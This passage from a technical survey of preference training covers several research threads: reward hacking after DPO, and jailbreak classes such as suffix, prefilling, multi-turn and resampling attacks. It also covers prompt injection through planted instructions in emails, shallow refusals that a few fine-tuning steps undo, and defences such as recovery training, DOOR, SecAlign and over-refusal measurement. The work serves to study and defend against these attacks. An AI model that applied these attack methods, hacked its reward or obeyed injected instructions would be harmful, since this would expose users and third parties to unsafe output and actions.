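Even χPO's guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the ideal solution to its training problem. Barla and colleagues list removing such assumptions as a further open question.

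### Does a higher β make later hacking worse?

All these guarantees apply to a model that stops training after the offline stage. Using a larger β in DPO at that stage is a common precaution, but Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that it leads to more reward hacking if online training follows. They call a larger β more conservative, which differs from pessimism in the sense used above because β controls distance from the reference model regardless of coverage.

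Sahoo and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on UltraFeedback with three values of β, then trained each model online on GSM8K problems. The reward came from an ensemble of three small reward models, and the share of correct final answers was the true measure. They divided both measures by their starting values and subtracted the true measure from the reward. Their damage score adds up this gap over the run, counting only the steps where it is positive. The score was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

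Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05, but three values cannot support a p-value that low. Three scores can fall in six orders, so even if β had no effect, they would come out in increasing order one time in six. The p-value is therefore at least 0.17, or 0.33 for a two-sided test.

The online stage also differed between runs, because its penalty for moving away from the DPO model is proportional to the same β. The numerator of the penalty's coefficient was 7.7 times as large in the most conservative run as in the least conservative, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the offline β from that of the online penalty.

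The damage score is doubtful. The gap was negative for most of the training and reached about −3 million at the lowest β, probably because the starting accuracy was zero. The formula adds only about 0.0000001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36% would become roughly 3 million. If that happened, every step with any correct answers had a very large negative gap and added nothing to the damage. The lowest β would then have a low score because of the normalisation, whether or not the model hacked its reward.

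The proposed mechanism is that a large β makes the model's output less varied, leaving it fewer ways to improve without exploiting the reward. But the proof in the appendix concludes that entropy rises with β, meaning the output becomes more varied. This holds in a simple case. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal split is 73% to 27% at β = 1 and 99.995% to 0.005% at β = 0.1. However, the proof omits the reference model's contribution to the entropy, so its result does not hold for every reference model.

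The measurements provide little support for the mechanism either. Entropy before online training was almost the same for all three models, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative model gained a little entropy online instead of losing it. Its answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, although *Pessimism's Paradox* states in its conclusion that they were further away. The reward models did disagree more about those answers, with an average spread of 2.09, against 1.80 at the lowest β, but this is again a trend across three runs.

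Sahoo and colleagues fit a curve to the three scores and recommend keeping β below 1.08. They acknowledge that a curve with three adjustable parameters fits three points exactly, and that the claim needs to be tested with more values of β and on other model families. They suggest five to eight values spanning two orders of magnitude, with at least three seeds for each. Such a study would also have to use the same online penalty for every model and a damage score that is not divided by the starting accuracy.

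## Adversarial prompts and refusals learned from preference pairs

Adversarial prompts differ from ordinary distribution shift because an attacker deliberately looks for prompts on which a model fails and then uses them.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get past the model's refusals. Prompt injection usually involves a third party, who plants instructions in material the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. The planted request can look harmless because the same task, such as forwarding a file, would be normal if the user had asked for it.

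Jailbreaks fall into a few broad classes. Suffix attacks add an automatically chosen string to the request, prefilling attacks write the start of the model's answer, and multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation. Rephrasing attacks disguise the request, and resampling attacks collect many answers and keep the most harmful.

### Why average-case training gives no bound

Let f(x) be the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to prompt x, and P(x) the share of x among the training prompts. If the average failure rate over those prompts is ε, then P(x) × f(x) cannot exceed ε, so

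f(x) ≤ ε / P(x)

For ε = 0.001 and a prompt that makes up one in a million of those sent, the bound is 1,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The model could fail on this prompt every time and add only 0.000001 to the average failure rate. Ordinary users would almost never send the prompt, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

Robust losses give limited protection against adversarial prompts. An attacker who always sends the prompt x creates a distribution at total variation distance 1 − P(x) from the training distribution, where P(x) is the probability of x in training. An ambiguity set includes the attacker's distribution only if its radius is almost 1, and a method that reweights existing examples cannot train on x unless x is in the dataset. *TPO*'s prompt perturbation covers new prompts, but only those whose embeddings are close to a training prompt's.

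### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test replays existing prompts, often ones optimised against a different model. Weaker adaptive tests rerun a standard automated attack on the defended model, while in stronger ones an attacker studies the defence and designs an attack against it.

Testing a model with old attacks is most misleading for suffix attacks. A suffix found by searching against one model depends on fine details of that model, so almost any further training may stop it from working. Old suffixes can therefore succeed less often even when the model is no harder to attack with new ones. Some of the gains reported for earlier defences have disappeared under stronger adaptive tests.

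### Refusals a few tokens deep

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose safety training cuts the chance that a model starts a harmful answer to 0.1%, but leaves an 80% chance that it finishes one already started. The complete harmful answer then has a probability of 0.08%, so the model looks safe in ordinary use. But if an attacker supplies the start, the model has an 80% chance of finishing the answer.

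*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training tends to change mainly the first few tokens of a model's answers. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers started the answers of the pretrained version, which has had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. With the same opening, the rate for pretrained Gemma 7B fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can thus appear safe after learning little more than a few opening words. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the chat models and their pretrained versions was also much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

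They trace the shortcut to the training data. People don't write example answers that start to comply and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores the model's own answers, and once these all begin with a refusal, training never penalises what the model would have written after a different opening.

DPO can have this problem too, even though its rejected answers contain the full harmful text. Its loss depends on the log-probability of the whole answer, so one large drop at the first token of a rejected answer widens the margin as much as many small drops spread over the text. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, found that DPO mainly changed the first few tokens in the models they trained.

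Qi and colleagues found further evidence by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. After six gradient steps, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens of an answer. The full attack produced a rate of 88.9% under the ordinary loss, but 4.6% under a modified loss that strongly restrained changes only at the first five tokens. A weak restraint on every token did not prevent the increase.

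Their repair for prompt attacks is to train on safety recovery examples, in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. With h for a harmful answer, k for the number of its tokens shown to the model, and r for the refusal, the loss is

α × average of −log π(r | x, first k tokens of h) + (1 − α) × imitation loss on harmless prompts

This is SFT, not preference training. The researchers used 256 harmful prompts and α = 0.2. Half the time k was zero, and otherwise it lay between 1 and 100. These are the attack success rates for Llama 2 7B Chat:

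| Attack | Kind of test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | Fixed openings | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | Fixed openings | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix, HEx-PHI prompts | Rerun on each model | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Suffix, AdvBench prompts | Rerun on each model | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Resampling, HEx-PHI prompts | Rerun on each model | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Resampling, MaliciousInstruct prompts | Rerun on each model | 84.3% | 1.0% |

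The suffix test is fairly demanding, because the researchers ran the search ten times per model and averaged the three most successful runs. Nearly one in five suffix attacks still worked. The model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, but that benchmark covers ordinary requests and does not measure over-refusal.

The phrase "a few tokens deep" somewhat understates the reach of DPO, which has some effect deep into an answer, though much less than it could. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of a rejected answer. Between positions 20 and 100, standard DPO scored 3.3 on average, while a staged version of preference training scored 9.0.

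*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal states separate harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is strong only when one inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and is weak in the states of the text being written. This suggests that the model can detect that its answer has become harmful, but that this has little influence on the next word.

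### Abilities that training bypasses

If safety training erased harmful abilities, an attacker would gain nothing by getting past a refusal. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such erasure in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, after training it with DPO to avoid offensive language.

Each layer of the model contains a block that adds up a long list of vectors v, each multiplied by an activation:

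output = Σ g( h · k_i ) × v_i

Here h is the model's current hidden vector and k_i is a key that determines when v_i contributes. The function g is close to zero when its input is well below zero. The researchers trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from the model's hidden vectors, with 94% accuracy. They then searched for the vectors v_i most similar to the direction the classifier had learned. Several of these vectors raised the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them during generation lowered the average toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirms that it contributes to toxic output.

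DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered the score further, to 0.208. Yet every set of weights stayed almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, and so did the toxic vectors. Instead, small shifts across many layers moved the hidden vector h away from the keys that trigger the toxic vectors. If h · k_i falls from 2 to −3, for example, v_i contributes almost nothing even though it is still there. Lee and colleagues could bring back the toxic behaviour by reactivating these vectors.

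The near-identical weights are weak evidence by themselves, since a short fine-tuning run usually changes weights very little. The recovery of the old behaviour is more convincing, and it fits with how quickly Llama 2 lost its refusals under fine-tuning. But the experiment tested offensive continuations in one small model, GPT-2 medium, which never learned to refuse requests, so extending the result to refusals in modern models is an inference.

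### DPO's weak push towards refusing

Zhao, Cai and colleagues blame the DPO loss itself. It uses a single weight, β × σ(−margin), both to raise the refusal's probability and to lower the harmful answer's. This weight shrinks as the margin grows, even if the refusal has become no more likely. Suppose that, at β = 0.5, training makes the harmful answer e^10 times less likely and leaves the refusal's probability unchanged. The margin is then 5 and σ(−5) is about 0.007, so the loss now barely pushes the model towards refusing.

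Their measurements agree with this, since the DPO model gave refusal tokens an even lower probability after a harmful opening than the original model did. The experiments on likelihood displacement showed a related failure, in which DPO lowered refusal rates because most of the preference pairs contained two refusals.

Dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR) separates the two jobs. With s for the safe answer and h for the harmful one, its loss is

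−log π(s | x, first k tokens of h) − (2/β) log σ( −β log( π(h|x) / π_ref(h|x) ) )

The first term is the imitation loss on safety recovery examples. The second, negative preference optimisation, resembles DPO with the preferred answer removed. Its push against the harmful answer has weight 2σ(β × log-ratio of h), which starts at 1 and falls to 0.01 in the example above. The first term's push towards the refusal does not depend on how far the harmful answer's probability has fallen, and fades only as the refusal becomes nearly certain.

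A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. A token's weight is

( π*(token) / π_ref(token) )^(1/τ)

where π* is a model already trained for safety, in practice with DPO. At τ = 5, a token that π* makes 32 times as likely gets a weight of 2. Words such as "cannot" receive high weights, although the weights are noisy.

The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already instruction-tuned, on 400 harmful prompts and 400 ordinary ones. A copy of the model that they had deliberately made unsafe wrote the harmful answers. To measure over-refusal they used XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. These are the results for Llama, where lower is better in every column:

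| Training | Prefilling | Suffix | Automated prompt search | Multi-turn | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| SFT with recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% | 40.4% |

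In all of these tests, the researchers developed the suffixes, the prompts found by search and the conversations against the original model, then replayed them on the trained models. The table therefore does not show what a new search against the trained models would find.

Recovery examples alone account for most of the improvement against prefilling attacks, and DOOR adds another 1.6 points. None of the DPO or SFT variants helps much against multi-turn attacks. W-DOOR reduces the number of successful attacks from 49 to 42 in 94 conversations. Representation rerouting, which alters the model's internal representations of harmful content and uses no preference pairs, did much better on three of the four attacks. The comparison favoured it, because its training data resembled the benchmark used for the suffix and search attacks, and its examples of harmless behaviour included XSTest.

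DPO had the highest over-refusal rate, while DOOR left the rate almost unchanged and W-DOOR raised it by 3 points. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suggest that W-DOOR raised it because the opening of a harmful answer, cut at a random point, is sometimes harmless, which teaches the model to refuse after ordinary words. But they found that over-refusal did not grow with longer training and often fell while resistance to prefilling improved. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the paper counts 350 safe queries in XSTest, but the benchmark has only 250, alongside 200 unsafe ones. Some of the refusals may therefore have been correct.

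### Safety labels and balanced pairs

SafeDPO (2025) starts from a problem in the data. Annotators who judge general quality sometimes prefer a helpful but dangerous answer to a refusal. In the format that *Suan* (2026) describes, each answer therefore carries a label for whether it is safe. SafeDPO swaps any pair in which the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, then trains with

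loss = −log σ( margin − Δ × (u_l − u_w) )

where u is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The Δ applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and it demands a wider margin from them. At Δ = 2, the gradient weight on such a pair starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5 (times β). *BSO* (2026) points out that the added margin is a heuristic and does not follow from the underlying safety objective.

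Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, compare SafeDPO with their own method, B-DPO. They think that DPO overfits to whichever answer in a pair the model already "comprehends" better. They measure comprehension by mutual information, I, which is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt minus its uncertainty with the prompt. B-DPO multiplies the two implicit rewards by

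λ_w = 2 I_l^α / ( I_w^α + I_l^α ) and λ_l = 2 I_w^α / ( I_w^α + I_l^α )

and then uses the DPO loss, with an extra factor that keeps the overall size of the gradient the same as in DPO. At the recommended α = 1.5, if the preferred answer has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, λ_w is 0.52 and λ_l is 1.48.

They trained three 7B models on 20,000 pairs, half of them with unsafe prompts. The table shows the models' safety scores converted to attack success rates. The suffix test is fixed, because the suffixes were transferred from elsewhere. The rewriting test is adaptive, because another language model revises its prompt up to 20 times in response to the defended model, but the procedure is standard and takes no account of the defence.

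| Model | Attack | Before | DPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | Suffix | 2.6% | 6.5% | 9.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | Rewriting | 42% | 24% | 32% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | Suffix | 23.0% | 34.8% | 53.3% | 18.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Rewriting | 68% | 28% | 22% | 20% |
| Vicuna 7B | Suffix | 24.7% | 9.5% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | Rewriting | 56% | 44% | 48% | 42% |

DPO made Qwen and Mistral more vulnerable to adversarial suffixes, and SafeDPO made them more vulnerable still, even though both methods improved refusals of plain harmful requests. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to another. B-DPO did best throughout, but on the rewriting test, which has only 50 prompts, it beat the best alternative by just one or two prompts on each model.

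The researchers used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so none of these results measure over-refusal. Scores on general benchmarks changed little, but those benchmarks contain few requests that a cautious model would wrongly refuse.

The explanation behind B-DPO is also hard to reconcile with DOOR's. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that on unsafe prompts, models usually have higher mutual information with the safe answer, in which case B-DPO weakens the push towards the refusal and strengthens the push against the harmful answer. DOOR, however, was designed because the push towards the refusal is already too weak. Both papers report better safety than DPO. B-DPO's ablation on Qwen suggests that the balancing explains only part of its improvement. On a set of plain harmful requests, the safety score rose from 84.0% to 85.3% with the λ weights alone, 86.6% with the scaling factor alone, and 92.0%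 with both.

The choice of pairs may matter as much as the loss. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) represent each pair by the difference between its answers' hidden vectors and choose a subset whose differences point in many directions. They report that training on 30,000 of 259,000 safety pairs gave most of the gains of training on the full set. Their attack tests use three fixed prompt collections and one automated search, and their utility tests cover truthfulness and toxicity but not over-refusal.

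### Reasoning before refusing

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for fragile refusals, namely that models respond to the surface features of a request without reasoning about why it is harmful. They disabled the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most useful for distinguishing true answers from false ones. Classifiers using the model's internal states then did little better than chance on reasoning, but still separated safe from unsafe text almost perfectly.

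This shows that recognising harmful text does not require those heads. It is less clear that this is why refusals are shallow. The reasoning classifiers had reached only a little over 60% beforehand, and detecting harm in a plainly worded request may be easier.

Their remedy has two stages. SFT first teaches the model to write out its reasoning before the final answer. Alignment-weighted DPO (AW-DPO) then applies a separate DPO loss to each part:

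loss = w_reasoning × DPO loss on the reasoning + w_answer × DPO loss on the final answer

A judge model scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and the final answer in both the preferred and the rejected output. Each part's weight is proportional to the difference between its two scores. If the scores differ by 1 point for the reasoning and 4 points for the final answer, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. This weighting is meant to correct cases where safe reasoning leads to an unsafe answer or the reverse, which made up about 15% of the failures after the first stage.

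The researchers tested the method on 20 types of rephrased prompt from SORRY-Bench, all fixed in advance. These are the average attack success rates:

| Model | Pretrained | SFT with safety reasoning | DPO | AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.3% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.4% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

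Most of the reduction comes from teaching the model to reason about safety. The gap between the last two columns does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the DPO baseline appears to have followed ordinary safety SFT without written reasoning. AW-DPO still did better than DPO in a separate comparison on Llama 3.1 8B using the same data. The AW-DPO model also remained safe under a fixed attack meant to make it skip its reasoning.

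Hu and colleagues measure utility by accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, which does not show whether a model over-refuses. AW-DPO lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy by about 3 points compared with the SFT stage and had little effect on the other models. They also report that DPO reduced Mistral's accuracy to 41.45%, but they give exactly the same mean and spread for DPO on Llama 2, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

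### Training against an attacker

The methods so far train on prompts that existed before training. Adversarial training searches for a damaging prompt at every step and trains the model to withstand it. Searching over text is slow, because words are discrete and each candidate needs a separate evaluation. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) search over the prompt's embeddings instead, where gradients point directly to a harmful change. One version of their method uses the IPO loss. In outline, it is

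( log-ratio of w given x + δ − log-ratio of l given x + δ − 1/(2β) )²

where w is the refusal, l is the harmful answer, and δ is the small change to the embeddings that does most to draw out the harmful answer.

An embedding can move to points that correspond to no actual text, so the model defends against more inputs near a prompt than an attacker could type. But a small δ does not cover a conversation that approaches a harmful request over ten messages, because that conversation is far from the original prompt. A larger δ would include more attacks, but it would also include harmless requests with similar wording, which leads directly to over-refusal. AdvGame, covered in a later section, trains an attacker model alongside the defended one.

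SecAlign (2024) uses preference optimisation to defend against prompt injection. Each training prompt contains a user's instruction and some data, with another instruction planted in the data. The preferred answer follows the user's instruction, and the rejected answer follows the planted one. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss. Preference pairs suit this problem because developers can construct them automatically from existing instruction data, without anyone having to judge which answer is better.

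The method depends on marking clearly which text comes from the user and which is data. The model should ignore injected instructions rather than refuse the task, so the equivalent of over-refusal is ignoring text in a document that the user did want it to act on. A request to "follow the steps in this email" makes it hard to tell which instructions to ignore. As with jailbreaks, good performance on injections resembling those in training is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who can try new ones against the trained model.

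### Refusal training as one layer

Zhao, Cai and colleagues suggest combining refusal training with other defences, such as detectors for adversarial prompts. The results support this. After recovery training, a rerun suffix attack on Llama 2 still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time, and multi-turn attacks on Llama 3 succeeded in almost half of the test conversations even with W-DOOR. An output filter has the advantage that it can check the harmful text itself, however the attacker disguised the request. For prompt injection, a system can require the user's approval before it sends a file, which limits the damage when an attack succeeds.

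Adding layers of defence helps less when they fail on the same inputs. If refusal training lets through 10% of attacks and a filter independently misses 10% of harmful answers, only 1% get past both. If the attacks that defeat one also defeat the other, the figure remains 10%, and an adaptive attacker will look for those attacks. Extra layers can also block more harmless requests. Two layers that each block 3% could together block up to 6%, so developers need to measure over-refusal for the whole system as well as for the model.

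Layering also requires control over how people use the model. A company that serves a model through its own interface can filter answers, forbid prefilling and restrict fine-tuning, for example with Qi and colleagues' loss that protects the first five tokens. Someone who downloads an open model can remove an external filter, prefill answers and fine-tune the model without restriction. Open models therefore depend far more on safety training, which six gradient steps largely undid in Llama 2.

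## Why online training can beat offline training

The DPO loss constrains only the few answers in the dataset, so probability can move to other answers during training, and offline training never checks those. Online training samples from the model as it learns, so those answers would appear in the samples, and a judge or a penalty could correct the bad ones.

A shift towards answers that nobody has compared can also be an improvement. Suppose an answer can be polite, accurate, both or neither, and each kind starts with 25% of the probability. The dataset shows only that answers with one of these qualities beat answers with neither. If training multiplies an answer's weight by e² for each good quality, answers with both end at 78% and each kind with only one ends at about 10%. Every kind of answer in the dataset becomes less likely, while the best kind, which was not in the dataset, becomes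 more likely. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can extrapolate like this when the model scores answers by features they share. A model that treats every answer separately cannot extrapolate in this way and may favour a bad answer instead.

How much fresh samples help depends on what training does with them. The simplest use needs no judge at all.

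### A penalty on the model's own answers

RLHF applies its KL penalty to answers the model has just written. Song and colleagues analyse the effect in terms of coverage, assuming that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset. Global coverage means that some constant C satisfies

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every policy π, prompt x and answer y. One such policy always gives the reference model's least likely answer, so C is at least 1 divided by that answer's probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 10^1000 possible texts of 200 tokens, so C would be at least 10^1000. This condition is stricter than a limit on concentrability, which averages the ratio instead of taking its maximum. Partial coverage makes the same demand only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model, so C can be much smaller.

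Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO can fail without global coverage, whereas partial coverage is enough for RLHF if the reward model's scores are bounded. Their counterexample for DPO needs only three answers. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B but never C, and after training the implicit rewards of A and B are both 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, each answer is then e^(−0.1) times, or 90.5%, as likely as it should be, and the missing 9.5% of the probability goes to C. Both rewards are off by the same amount, so the margin between A and B is exactly right and the error does not change the DPO loss.

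An online method would sample C about once in ten answers and penalise it heavily, because the reference model never gives it. The size of the penalty also limits how far RLHF's ideal solution can drift. The reference model has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so a policy that beats it must earn at least as much extra reward as it pays in penalty. If all scores lie between −R and R, the extra reward cannot exceed 2R, and therefore

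KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ≤ 2R / β

DPO has no equivalent limit, because its implicit reward can take any value. Part of the theoretical advantage therefore comes from bounding the reward, not from sampling. Song and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores. They acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can still permit large errors, which is the weakness χPO targets. DPO's failure is also less extreme in practice than in the proof, because a real language model gives every text some probability, which keeps the divergence finite.

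Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds the missing penalty to DPO. It trains on the original pairs with the DPO loss, samples answers from the current model, and subtracts a multiple of their KL divergence from the objective. Nobody judges the samples. On the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and three runs per method, the results were:

| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL divergence | HyPO KL divergence |
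|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

The standard deviation between runs reached 2.5 points, so the gain for the smaller model is fairly uncertain. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 28.4% to 30.7%. HyPO still fell short of published PPO results on the summaries. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not explain every benefit of online RLHF.

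### When both routes lead to the same model

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins with a theorem that seems to imply that online training has no advantage. The paper shares three authors with *The Importance of Online Data*.

RLHF first picks the reward function that best explains the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to find the policy that best balances that reward against the KL penalty. If the functions the reward model can express are exactly the implicit rewards of the possible policies, DPO chooses from the same set of functions by the same criterion. Reinforcement learning then produces the policy with the chosen implicit reward, which is the policy DPO finds directly. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods share the same optima in this case, regardless of how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible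 answers. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the network can represent it.

This does not contradict Song and colleagues, who allow DPO an unbounded reward but RLHF only a bounded one. The two methods can differ if one can express, or tends to learn, reward functions that the other does not.

Sampling alone cannot supply new information about human preferences. In the usual pipeline, the reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and its scores for new answers only extrapolate from those comparisons. Swamy and colleagues give an example using a variant of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which treats example answers as preferred and the model's own samples as rejected. If the loss is linear, the expected training step is identical to that of SFT, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 and so the push against the model's own samples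 averages out to zero. A sample can affect training on average only if something distinguishes it from the others, such as its log-ratio in a KL penalty or a judge's verdict.

### The same loss with fresh answers

Experiments in 2024 nevertheless tended to favour online methods. Song and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues (not the group behind KLDPO) found that PPO did better than DPO and argued that PPO rules out more undesirable policies. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the online advantage and rejected all but one, concluding that sampling from the current model was indispensable. Guo and colleagues developed a version of online DPO in which a language model judges each new pair. These results are now dated. Comparing PPO with DPO also cannot show whether the loss or the data explains the difference, because both change at once.

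Swamy and colleagues therefore used the DPO loss throughout. They trained an explicit reward model on the same Reddit comparisons as offline DPO, starting from the same SFT model. For online DPO, the current model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's favourite and least favourite became the new pair. The hyperparameters stayed the same. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human summaries, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs:

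| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| SFT, then two passes of offline DPO | 52.2% | – |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| SFT, then offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO starting from the SFT model beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes, with the same number of training steps and no additional human judgements. The method is only partly online, because the model writes all its answers before the online stage begins. Running online DPO after offline DPO also improved the 1.4B model more than a second offline pass did. That comparison is less controlled, because the online stage measures the KL penalty from the DPO model, which leaves more room to move away from the SFT model.

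Pairs made from the best and worst of 25 answers may also be more informative than the pairs of summaries that people happened to compare. In a further experiment, the researchers built a new offline dataset from the SFT model's own answers, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO from the SFT model then roughly matched offline DPO. So one fresh batch from the starting model brought no clear benefit when the offline pairs already came from that model, but another batch sampled after offline DPO still helped.

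The other experiments test rival explanations. Using nearly three times as many prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that additional samples don't help just by making optimisation easier. Online training after DPO still helped on the dataset written by the SFT model alone, which is evidence against the idea that reward models are better only because they can learn from more varied data.

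Swamy and colleagues also doubt that regularisation explains the whole gap, because their offline and online runs used the same DPO regulariser. This argument is weaker than it looks, because online training applies the same formula to answers the current model gives, a difference Song and colleagues consider important. Stronger evidence for their doubt is that HyPO still trails PPO even though it adds the penalty explicitly.

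### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues prefer to explain the advantage of online training by a generation-verification gap, meaning that good answers are easier to recognise than to produce. In a maze, for example, a reward model needs to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. Comparisons of a few routes give no information about most junctions.

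Neural networks often learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. RLHF may therefore first find a simple reward function and then look for a policy that is optimal for it. DPO searches directly among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are not optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the reinforcement learning stage can represent its ideal solutions, RLHF gives the same result as fitting the comparisons while considering only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Nobody knows a practical way to impose that restriction on DPO directly.

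On this account, reinforcement learning finds the policy that a simple reward implies, and the samples need not contain new information about preferences. The advantage of online training should disappear with unlimited comparisons, because they would specify the right policy everywhere. In the experiments, it stayed roughly constant when the researchers varied the dataset's size. They take this to mean that even the full dataset is far too small to specify a good summariser. That is plausible, but the prediction remains untested.

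Three further results support the idea:

- Reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the policy's own size, and larger ones gave no visible improvement. Judging summaries thus seems to require less capacity than writing them.
- For summaries of just two words, where writing should be hardly more complex than judging, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
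- When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a hidden reference summary, the score went from 0.354 after offline DPO to 0.352 after online DPO. A judge for this task would need to know every reference, and anyone who knew the references could simply copy them.

These tests fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. Two-word summaries also have far fewer possible answers, so a dataset covers them better, and the coverage explanation would predict a small gap too. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model never saw the references for new posts, so it could hardly have learned to score summaries of them accurately. An inaccurate reward model would remove the online advantage under almost any explanation.

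The hypothesis must also fit the proof by Razin and colleagues that DPO can learn to rank answers without learning to write them. Swamy and colleagues found that explicit reward models ranked held-out pairs better than implicit ones. They suggest this is because an implicit reward must learn something as complex as a policy to fit its training pairs. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens. If they are right, an explicit reward model could be the better judge even where judging is no simpler than writing. A decisive test would vary how hard the answers are to write while keeping coverage and the quality of the judge constant.

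### How each round can improve the next

In the experiments above, the judge had learned from old comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead studies online DPO when every new batch of answers receives accurate new judgements. In each round, the current model writes pairs of answers, true preferences determine the winners, and DPO trains on that batch, always with the original reference model.

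Let r be the distance between the current model's parameters and those of the ideal RLHF solution. C(r) measures how poorly a model at that distance can cover the ideal model's answers. It is 1 at r = 0 and can grow as fast as e^(2r). With n comparisons per round, and with constants and logarithms omitted, the bound on the next distance is

r_next² ∝ C(r) / n

A better model writes more informative answers, which lead to a still better model. Suppose C(r) = e^(2r), the model starts at r = 3, and the batch is large enough that r_next² = C(r) / 400. Over four rounds, the bound r falls to 1.0, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.05. If the starting model had written all four batches, the bound would be √(403 / 1600), or 0.50, which is ten times the final online bound.

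To reach an error of ε, an offline method needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, where C is the coverage coefficient at the start. Online DPO needs the larger of C × log(R/ε) and R²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where R is the largest starting distance the theory allows. But the first batch must be big enough. If the batch in the example were a tenth as large, the bound after one round would be 3.2, worse than at the start. Online training therefore gives little help with kinds of answer the model almost never produces.

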